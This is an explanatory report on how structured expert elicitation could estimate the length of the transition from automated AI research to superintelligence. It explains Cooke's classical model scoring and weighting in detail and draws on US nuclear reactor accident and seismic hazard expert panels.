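# Eliciting expert judgment on how long the transition to superhuman AI will take

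## The question and the basic ideas of structured elicitation

Transition speed is the time between two milestones in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). These are usually the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all of it without human help, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many writers call the interval "takeoff". Experts' estimates of its length range from weeks to more than a decade, and no data settle the question because no AI system has yet made this transition.

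Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and epidemiologists often have to advise on quantities that nobody has measured. They then use structured expert judgment, a documented procedure in which experts state their uncertainty as probabilities and an analyst combines the answers by an explicit rule. The question is whether such a procedure could produce estimates of how long the transition to superhuman AI will take that deserve some trust.

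The length of the transition affects how much time institutions have to prepare. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that the laws, institutions and physical defences needed against misuse of extremely advanced AI may take years to build, so governments that wait for such AI before starting will finish too late. They note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the prospect of decades of progress in a few years creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers. A twenty-year transition would give a legislature time to pass a law, see where it fails and amend it. In a short transition, experiments, supply chains and regulation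 could still slow change outside the laboratory, but institutions would have far less time to decide what superhuman systems should be allowed to do.

### Speed and dates

A timeline is the date at which AI reaches a single milestone. Suppose two experts both expect the full automation of AI research in 2028, but one expects superintelligence in spring 2029 and the other in the 2040s. Their timelines for the first milestone agree, but they should give a government very different advice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of takeoff as a separate disagreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND. They point out that even a very early date for human-level AI may be consistent with gradual progress afterwards.

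Forecasters can also agree on speed while disagreeing on dates. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, came with personal forecasts from two of its makers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that at the end of 2025, Lifland's median date for this milestone was mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Kokotajlo nevertheless described their thoughts on takeoff as "pretty similar". Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year, and a 60% chance within three.

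Forecast dates have since changed quickly. By November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. That forecast is a timeline. METR's estimate is also relevant to speed, because it concerns how much AI already accelerates AI research, but it doesn't cover how long it would take to get from such a researcher to superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including those of many sceptics. It also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay is a standard statement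 of the case for gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

The speed of takeoff and the date it starts are separate quantities, but they are related. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation tends to go with fast takeoff, partly because some of the same parameters drive both. Kokotajlo is unsure that this is right, because if automation comes late, vast amounts of computing hardware will have accumulated by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast. An analyst should therefore ask experts for the interval directly, preferably for several possible starting dates. Subtracting an expert's median date for one milestone from their median date for the next does not, in general, give their median for the time between them.

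The answer also depends on which milestones the question names. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades to centuries. Christiano defined takeoff as slow if economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Sarma and colleagues observe that the two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently if capabilities advance rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. Endpoints matter even within one project's forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes an estimate of 1.5 years from the AI Futures Project, but that interval ends at AI that dominates top human experts, which falls short of superintelligence as the project defines it. The estimate also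 assumes no regulation and a company that allocates its computing power in the usual way.

### Why automated research may set the pace

Those who expect a short transition usually reason from a feedback loop, which Chan and colleagues describe in two steps. AI systems that can do research add to an AI company's workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software improvements can feed back into the research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands of humans such companies now employ. Several frictions work against the loop. Research has diminishing returns, because the easy ideas run out and extra researchers duplicate one another's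 efforts. A number called *r*, the returns to research effort, indicates whether the growing workforce outruns this effect. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and the supply of either may lag behind. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up whatever depends on them. Other steps are slow regardless of the number of researchers; training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more.

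Experts' answers depend largely on how they rate these frictions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three positions. On the gradual view, AI moves from human level to well beyond it over years, with visible effects at each step. On the rapid view, the loop compresses years of progress into months or weeks. On the third view, a bottleneck persists, perhaps in hardware, data or theoretical insight, so a decade or more could pass between automated research and superintelligence. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on each friction and concluded that an intelligence explosion, their term for years of progress in months or less, is possible. They found the evidence mixed on compute, only indirect on hard-to-automate tasks, and lacking on slow processes, so expert judgment would have to fill those gaps.

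### Ranges, test questions and calibration

The target question in an elicitation asks for a quantity whose true value is unknown, such as how many months will pass between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence. The expert answers with quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. An expert who gives 6 months as the 5% quantile, 30 months as the 50% quantile and 15 years as the 95% quantile thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below 30 months, and has a 10% chance of falling outside the range from 6 months to 15 years. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for healthcare decisions, also describes the reverse approach, in which the analyst fixes the intervals and the expert assigns a probability to each.

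People often make their ranges too narrow. A builder is 90% sure that a new kitchen will take between four and seven weeks, and it takes eleven. One miss proves little, since one in ten 90% ranges should miss. But suppose the builder gives 90% ranges for twenty separate jobs, and nine of the jobs finish outside their ranges. If the builder's probabilities were right and the jobs were independent, the chance of nine or more misses would be less than one in ten thousand. This builder is badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often things happen.

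Calibration alone is not enough to make an estimate useful. A builder who always says a kitchen will take "between a day and three years" will rarely be wrong, but that range is too wide to plan around. Analysts therefore also measure information, which is how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with a flat spread. A good expert gives narrow ranges that still contain the truth as often as claimed, and some protocols combine the two qualities into a score.

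Soares and colleagues trace poor judgments to two kinds of bias. Cognitive biases lead experts to fix on the first number that comes to mind or to mistake what they can easily recall for what is likely. The other kind comes from having a stake in the outcome, and it is hard to avoid when judging transition speed. Much of the evidence about automated AI research consists of reports by researchers at leading AI companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that these researchers have incentives to emphasize AI's contribution.

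To find out how well experts are calibrated, the analyst adds seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have true values that the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, experts projected rates of antibiotic resistance, and the ten seed questions were about the same rates in past periods with available data. Transition speed has no past values, so its seed questions would have to be about related quantities. Material for those questions is also limited; Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

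Once several experts have answered, an analyst can combine their probability distributions with a formula. The simplest is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the distributions. The weights may be equal, or they may depend on how each expert did on the seed questions. Alternatively, the experts can talk until they agree on a distribution. Soares and colleagues see merit in discussion where little is known, because experts can draw on one another's knowledge. They also warn that seeking consensus can make the final range artificially narrow, whereas with a formula, disagreement widens the range.

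Their guidance supports conflicting approaches to transition speed, because there is little evidence on the subject but decision-makers need to see the full spread of opinion. Showing the spread seems more important. If half a panel expects months and the other half decades, a narrow range in between would hide the panel's most important finding. Soares and colleagues also warn that sometimes so little is known, as with infection rates for a new virus, that experts are unlikely to narrow the range at all, and an elicitation may not be worth doing. Transition speed could be such a case.

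### Four protocols

The Delphi method dates from work Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits it with establishing the core principles of later protocols. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds without meeting. In the classic version, the answers are expected to converge, but a variant from the European Food Safety Authority stops after a fixed number of rounds and uses a formula to combine the answers that still differ.

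Cooke's classical model, from 1991, relies on testing. Each expert answers seed questions as well as target questions, and the analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges on the seed questions were well calibrated and informative. The experts need not interact.

In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a trained facilitator first collects each expert's judgment individually, then leads a discussion to reach a single probability distribution for the group. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone.

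IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make a second round of private estimates. The analyst combines the second-round estimates by formula, with or without weights from seed questions. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains, and the experts don't have to agree.

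Experts using IDEA give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts set that confidence level themselves should reduce overconfidence. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, is written for conservation scientists, most of whom still consult experts informally. In a related case study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that pooled group judgments almost always beat those of individuals.

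Researchers have used IDEA to study AI, mostly to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts judged how much AI systems of differing ability would help attackers. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses for a single ransomware scenario, each with a range and a written rationale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds a step after the first round that summarizes the estimates by their medians, to limit the influence of outliers. These studies show that a formal protocol can be used for questions about AI, though it takes some of the experts' time. But the questions are about what people could do with an AI system whose ability is described by a set of test tasks. Cybersecurity experts know a good deal about attackers, whereas no one has comparable experience with AI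 systems that improve themselves.

### Deep disagreement

Two experts may agree on how AI progress works and differ only over a number, such as how fast new ideas become harder to find. Better data would bring their estimates together. In a deep disagreement, they differ over which model of the world applies as well as over its inputs. For instance, one expert treats AI research as a self-reinforcing loop, while another thinks that hardware or missing theoretical insight limits progress regardless of the size of the workforce.

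The choice of model can change the answer a great deal, as the AI Futures Project found when it revised its model. In the earlier version, with median settings, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research took about 30% less time than the one before, so progress accelerated. The revised model centres on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With median settings and only taste improving, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The forecasters attributed their lower estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff mainly to the new framework. Kokotajlo wrote that, at that stage, disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter's value.

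Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in forecasts of dates and risks, where people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. This distinction matters in an elicitation because discussion that clarifies wording and shares data can reduce disagreement about inputs but leave disagreement about models unchanged. If both camps' models imply the same answers to the seed questions, good scores on those questions also cannot show which camp is right about the transition.

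## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out the classical model in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and uses the seed questions to measure how well the data support it.

Everyone agrees to the rule before anybody knows what result it will produce. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) calls this "rational consensus". The experts don't have to personally believe the result, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to name a requirement of scientific method that the procedure violated. This is attractive for a subject like transition speed, since people who disagree about the answer might still agree on the method for reaching it.

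### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer falls into these bins, from lowest to highest, with probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). These probabilities are the same for every question, so a single test can cover questions with answers in dollars, months and percentages.

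Let N be the number of seed questions. The analyst counts how many of the N true values fell in each bin and divides by N, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between the shares and the probabilities is the relative information of s with respect to p:

I(s; p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin contributes zero. I(s; p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they differ more.

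Some mismatch is bound to occur by luck. If the expert's probabilities are correct and the true values fall into the bins independently of one another, then for large N the quantity 2N·I(s; p) follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one). The calibration score C is the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one:

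C = P(χ² ≥ 2N·I(s; p))

where χ² is a variable with that distribution. C is therefore a p-value. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the expert's probabilities are unlikely to be correct.

Now suppose that Experts A and B answer the same ten seed questions.

| | Stated probability | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
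| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| I(s; p) | | | 0.044 | 1.057 |
| 2N·I(s; p) | | | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Calibration score C | | | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

For Expert A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four bins sum to 0.044, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives a statistic of 0.89. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so a well-calibrated expert might well produce A's record. For Expert B, seven of the ten true values fell outside the 90% ranges. The lowest bin alone contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), or 0.83, and the statistic is 21.1. A well-calibrated expert would score that high by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

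A's score is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a score of 1 would require the true values to split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. The test also gets stricter as N grows. If B had answered 20 questions with the same proportions in each bin, the statistic would have doubled and the score would have dropped to about four in a billion. To compare scores from two studies, an analyst therefore has to use the smaller N in the formula for both.

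Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert whose answers match those of someone with A's counts, except that four of the medians are exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so the counts become 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score drops to 0.39. They add that the chi-squared distribution approximates the statistic's real behaviour poorly with only ten seeds, and they advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good calibration. But the weights use the exact score, so having better medians would leave this expert with less than half the weight of a colleague with A's score and the same information.

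Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten seeds can reveal only gross differences between experts. A common rule of thumb for such tests is to have at least five expected observations in each bin, and ten seeds give the outer bins only half an expected observation each. Cooke defends ten as a compromise that keeps the burden on experts tolerable, since the differences within panels are usually gross. The results in Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, support this. Of 322 experts in 33 studies, only 87 scored above 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001, so Expert B is not unusual.

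### The information score

To compute the information score, the analyst chooses a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a range. The range covers every expert's quantiles for the question, and the true value if known, plus a 10% margin at each end. Within each bin, the analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly, because this adds the least to what the expert said.

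Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the fractions of the range that the expert's four bins take up. The information score on question j is

Infⱼ = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

This is the same measure as before, applied to the gap between the expert's probabilities and the background. The expert's overall information score, Inf, is the average of Infⱼ over the N seeds.

Hanea and Nane give examples of information scores for a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 halve that range and score about 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, although their 90% range is three times as wide, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17. Experts can raise their scores just by moving their quantiles closer together, because the true value affects the score only by occasionally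 widening the background range.

The choice of background could matter a lot for transition speed. Suppose one expert gives quantiles of 1, 4 and 16 months, and another gives 15, 60 and 240 months. They are equally unsure in proportional terms, since each allows for a factor of four on either side of the median. On a uniform background from 0 to 264 months, however, the first expert scores 2.67 and the second scores 0.21. The first expert's range looks precise because it occupies a small part of a long scale. On a log-uniform background, which treats the step from 1 month to 2 as equal to the step from 10 to 20, both score 0.54.

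Cooke recommends the log-uniform background for quantities that people think about in orders of magnitude, and the length of the transition seems to be one. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use it when the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, which these answers don't. An analyst would have to choose a background before seeing the experts' answers.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight, before scaling, is the product of the two scores:

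w = C × Inf if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Experts whose calibration scores fall below the cut-off α get no weight. The analyst divides each weight by the panel's total so that the weights add up to one, then uses them to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool.

Because the model multiplies the calibration and information scores, an expert needs to do well on both to get a large weight. Suppose Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B, whose ranges are much narrower, has a score of 2. Adding the two scores would give B a total of 2.00 and A 1.83, so B would get the larger weight. Multiplying them gives A 0.83 and B 0.0002. B then gets about 0.02% of the total weight without a cut-off, and none with any ordinary cut-off. B would need an information score about 8,000 times A's to get the same weight as A.

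Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In practice, calibration therefore largely determines the weights, and information separates experts whose calibration is similar. Cooke chose the information measure partly because it responds only modestly to large changes in an expert's answers, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by stating very narrow ranges.

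### Choosing the cut-off

The theory behind the weights requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't fix its value. The usual solution, which Cooke (2008) credits to the statistician Simon French in *Response to discussants*, is to pick the value that gives the pool itself the best score.

The analyst needs to check only a few values of α, because the pool changes only when α passes one of the experts' calibration scores. Setting α to the lowest score keeps everyone in the pool. Raising it to each successive score drops the worst-calibrated remaining expert, until only the best-calibrated one is left. The analyst builds each of these pools, calculates its quantiles for the seed questions, and scores it as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the pool with the highest product of calibration and information scores.

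Colson and Cooke describe how the model was applied in a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The equally weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.044, while the optimised pool scored 0.93 and gave weight to only two experts. On the target questions, the two pools had similar medians, but the 90% ranges from equal weighting were about a third wider on average. The 0.93 score was calculated on the same seed questions used to select the two experts, so separate tests are needed to establish how well the optimised pool would do on new questions.

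An analyst could go further and search for the weights that give the pool its best score. Cooke and Goossens reject this because the weights would no longer reflect how individual experts performed. In a study of Dutch office rents, the search would have given weight to a portfolio manager with a calibration score of 0.02 and none to a colleague who scored 0.15. Experts would see such weights as arbitrary and might skew their answers to influence the outcome.

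Optimising the cut-off often gives weight to very few experts. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, a single expert received all the weight. Defenders of the method say the other experts still contribute, because everyone's quantiles help set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe an elicitation about ice sheets in which removing an expert with zero weight cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

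That contribution is indirect, though. Suppose the only weighted expert on a panel expects the transition to take months. An unweighted colleague who expects decades can widen the range over which the pool spreads its last 5% of probability, but can't change how it distributes the other 95%.

Analysts who want a broader pool can instead set α at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, which keeps every expert with acceptable calibration, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. Willy Aspinall, who has run many elicitations with the classical model, prefers to include everyone. Cooke says this is not quite consistent with the theory but has worked well in practice.

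### Global weights and item weights

The weights described so far are global weights. They use an expert's average information over all the seeds, so each expert has one weight for the whole study. Item weights use the information score for the question at hand:

wⱼ = C × Infⱼ if C ≥ α, and wⱼ = 0 otherwise

Item weights use the same calibration score but let an expert's weight vary from question to question. Someone who knows a lot about chip production and little about algorithms can give narrow ranges on the first subject and wide ranges on the second, and so get less weight on the second. This helps only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights do better when experts have had more training in probability. They use global weights unless item weights perform markedly better.

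Hanea and Nane compared global and item weights in 74 studies. Item weights gave a more informative pool in 57% of them, a better-calibrated pool in 21%, and a higher product of the two scores in 41%, so the comparison doesn't strongly favor either kind.

For transition speed, item weights bring back the problem of the background. If the two experts from the earlier example were equally well calibrated on the seeds, item weights with a uniform background would give the expert who expects a transition of months more than twelve times the weight of the one who expects years, only because short intervals look more precise on a scale of months. Global weights avoid this on the target question because they use information scores from the seeds alone.

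### Do experts gain by answering honestly?

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The classical model's weights have this property asymptotically, as the number of seed questions becomes very large.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that experts expect to score best in the long run by stating their true beliefs. An expert who does so expects the observed shares to approach p as the number of seeds grows, the statistic to keep its chi-squared distribution, and the calibration score to average about one half. An expert who states something else should expect the shares to settle away from p. I(s; p) then stays above some positive number, so 2N·I(s;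 p) grows with N and the calibration score approaches zero. Because the information score is bounded, no gain in information can make up for this loss.

Real studies have about ten seeds, and the argument can fail with so few. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each variable. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, lists Clemen among the critics who pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

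For example, with a single seed, the calibration score is 0.66 if the true value falls in either middle bin and 0.11 if it falls in an outer bin. An honest expert who is right about the probabilities can expect a score of about 0.60. An expert who makes the range so wide that the true value will almost certainly fall inside it can expect 0.66.

With ten seeds, an expert could deliberately produce A's counts. For four of them, the expert would set the 5% quantile absurdly low and the median absurdly high, so that the truth is sure to land between them. Similar tricks on the other six would fill the remaining bins. This would guarantee a calibration score of 0.83, while an honest and perfectly calibrated expert would average about half that. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only experts who think that each seed has the same chances of landing in the four bins and that the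 seeds are independent. An analyst would probably notice such strange quantiles, and most of them would lower the expert's information score. Still, the calibration score alone doesn't give experts a reason to be honest on every question.

Cooke replies that rules which do reward honesty on every question are bad at identifying good experts. If someone assigns a probability of one half to heads on each of 100 coin tosses, the standard rules give the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, also compare two imaginary weather forecasters over 1,000 days. They use the Brier score, a standard proper rule on which lower is better. One forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, on 15% of the days given a 15% chance, and so on. The other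 uses the same probabilities just as often, but it rains on 1% of the days given any chance below one half and on 99% of the rest. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34.

Nane and Cooke take this as proof that the Brier score doesn't measure quality, but the example is less decisive than they suggest. The badly calibrated forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and many people would prefer that forecast when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The example does show that the choice of scoring rule depends on what the user wants. The classical model suits users who will take the stated probabilities at face value. A government would have to do so with an estimate of transition speed, because it has no long record from which to correct the probabilities.

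Another limit is that the scoring encourages honesty only on questions whose answers the analyst will learn, and nobody can score the target question. An expert with a stake in AI policy could answer the seeds carefully, earn a large weight, and then deliberately skew the answer on transition speed. Mixing the seeds in with the targets makes this harder, but Hanea and Nane note that experts will recognise some of the seeds that concern the past.

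### What has to be true for the weights to mean anything

The method depends most heavily on the seeds resembling the targets, since the weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets. General-knowledge questions don't meet this condition. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than non-experts on questions such as the population of Venice, and that the results don't predict performance in the experts' own fields. Hanea and Nane recommend asking the seeds in the same format as the targets, because good performance on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

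Cooke and Goossens think the need for seeds also shows which problems suit expert judgment. Nobody needs a panel to find the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and no panel could determine the wishes of a god, because no one has relevant expertise. A suitable problem lies between these, such as how toxic a substance is to humans when researchers have tested it only on other species. Researchers can't in practice measure the toxicity to humans, but related measurements can supply the seeds. If an analyst can't find seeds that the study's users would accept as relevant, Cooke and Goossens say rational consensus is not a feasible goal. The analyst should then aim for something weaker, such as a survey of the range of expert opinion. Whether transition speed is a suitable problem depends on what related quantities researchers can measure.

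Experts also must not know the answers to the seed questions, because the classical model tests how well people judge their own uncertainty, and someone who remembers the true values has none to judge. An expert who knew all ten answers could give very narrow ranges around them, with five true values just below the median and five just above. The calibration score would be 0.55, the information score would be very high, and the expert might get most of the weight in the study just for remembering the answers. For this reason, Hanea and Nane say that in a remote elicitation with seed questions about the past, each expert should answer them live, with a facilitator on the call.

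Finally, the chi-squared calculation treats the seeds as independent. Cooke says the analyst wants the experts' answers to be independent, but doesn't claim that the experts see the questions as unrelated. Calleo, who has proposed a correction, objects that seeds often share a common cause, so one surprise can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score. This could easily happen with AI if, for example, all ten seeds were about how well AI systems will do on various tests by the end of a year, and progress that year was unexpectedly fast. Most of the true values could then land above the experts' 95% quantiles, and the formula would count one surprise as many separate errors.

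## Nuclear safety: reactor accident panels and the seismic hazard dispute

Nuclear engineers need probabilities for accidents that have hardly ever happened. They can't melt reactor cores repeatedly to measure how often the containment building holds, and large earthquakes are very rare in the eastern United States, where most of the country's nuclear plants are. US regulators have relied on experts for such questions since the 1970s, and have seen two respected teams study the same plants and reach conflicting results. Their experience is useful to anyone planning to ask experts how long the transition to superhuman AI will take.

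### Panels on reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first to use expert judgment extensively. Its analysts needed failure rates for many reactor components, and experts estimated them where records were missing. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* points out that the study had no comprehensive uncertainty analysis. Without one, a regulator can't tell whether a low risk estimate rests on good evidence or on guesses that happened to be low.

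The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a successor, NUREG-1150, in 1990, covering severe accidents at five US plants. Its designers wanted to answer critics of earlier risk studies, so they developed a ten-step procedure for questioning experts. They picked people with diverse opinions, selected the issues and wrote a statement of each. They trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and to watch for common biases. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them as a group, but each gave probabilities in a separate interview. The analysts combined the answers, asked the panel to review the result, and documented the reasoning along with the numbers.

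Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* lists six issues for the panel on events inside the reactor vessel. One was whether extreme heat would break a main coolant pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel. Another was whether the heat would rupture the thin tubes of a steam generator. If the pipe breaks first, radioactive gas escapes into the containment building, which may hold it, but if a steam generator tube breaks first, the gas can bypass the building and reach the open air.

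The analysts broke hard questions like these into parts. Suppose that gas bypasses the containment only if the cooling system stays at high pressure and a tube then breaks before anything else does. Two experts both give the first event a probability of 0.5. For the second event, given the first, one says 0.02 and the other says 0.2. Their overall answers are 1% and 10%, and the whole difference comes from their estimates of whether a tube breaks first. An analyst who had asked only for the overall probability would not have known the source of this tenfold disagreement.

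*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the method required equal weights. In the example, the combined probability would be 5.5%, whatever reasons the two experts had given. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that the project's own staff, rather than outside experts, served as the panel for some issues.

During the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission ran a joint study of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. The organisers asked panels of experts a total of 1,920 questions on subjects such as how the material spreads through the air. They wanted the answers to supply uncertainty ranges for two computer programs that calculate the consequences of accidents, the European COSYMA and the American MACCS.

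The organisers built on the NUREG-1150 procedure but asked about physical quantities instead of the programs' internal parameters. An expert can picture the concentration of a gas one kilometre downwind, and somebody could in principle measure it. A coefficient inside a program means little to anyone who doesn't use that program, and it becomes useless if the program changes. The change also made it easier to find seed questions, because researchers had measured some similar quantities in experiments.

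Even so, the joint study gave its experts equal weights. Cooke and Goossens call the goal of this approach "political consensus", meaning that each group with a stake gets the same number of seats on a panel and every seat counts the same. Seed questions are still useful in such a study because they can show how well the equally weighted pool is calibrated. Two public bodies on different continents may find it easier to accept equal weights than to tell a respected national expert that their weight is zero. A panel on transition speed with members from rival AI companies, governments and universities would face similar pressure.

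### Two estimates for the same plants

A seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake at or above a given level. It needs judgments about where earthquakes can start, how often they occur and how large they can get. It also needs judgments about ground motion, meaning how strongly an earthquake of a given magnitude shakes the ground at a given distance. The analyst divides the region into areas and combines the inputs in a formula:

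P(a) = 1 − exp(−t × Σ νᵢGᵢ(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that shaking reaches level a at least once in t years, and νᵢ is the expected number of earthquakes per year in area i above some minimum magnitude. Gᵢ(a) is the chance that one of those earthquakes shakes the site at level a or more, averaged over the possible magnitudes and distances. Suppose one area has 0.1 earthquakes a year, each with a 0.001 chance of shaking the site that strongly, and another has 0.02 a year, each with a 0.01 chance. The expected number of such shakings is then 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0003 a year, so the annual probability is about 3 in 10,000.

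Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives a hazard curve. Each combination of expert judgments gives a different curve, and analysts summarize them with a median curve or a mean curve. The two can differ greatly. Suppose four experts' judgments imply an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for some level of shaking, and a fifth expert's judgments imply 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert.

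In the late 1980s, two large studies produced hazard curves for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC and covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, did the other and covered most of the same sites. Budnitz and colleagues report that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites, while the medians differed much less. The gap had implications for policy, and several attempts to explain it fully failed.

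The US Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compares the two studies' median curves at 0.20 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At the typical site, Livermore's probability was 1.67 times EPRI's. The average ratio was higher, at 2.78, because their results differed greatly at some sites, especially those on soil.

The department repeated the comparison without one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whom it calls Expert 5. The ratio at the typical site fell from 1.67 to 1.06, so nearly all of the gap there disappeared. The average ratio fell from 2.78 to 1.69. On rock it fell from 2.24 to 1.29, but on soil it was still 2.30, so Expert 5 doesn't account for the whole disagreement. These ratios compare only median curves. A mean is much more sensitive to one high estimate, so Expert 5 probably raised Livermore's mean curves by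 more than its median curves.

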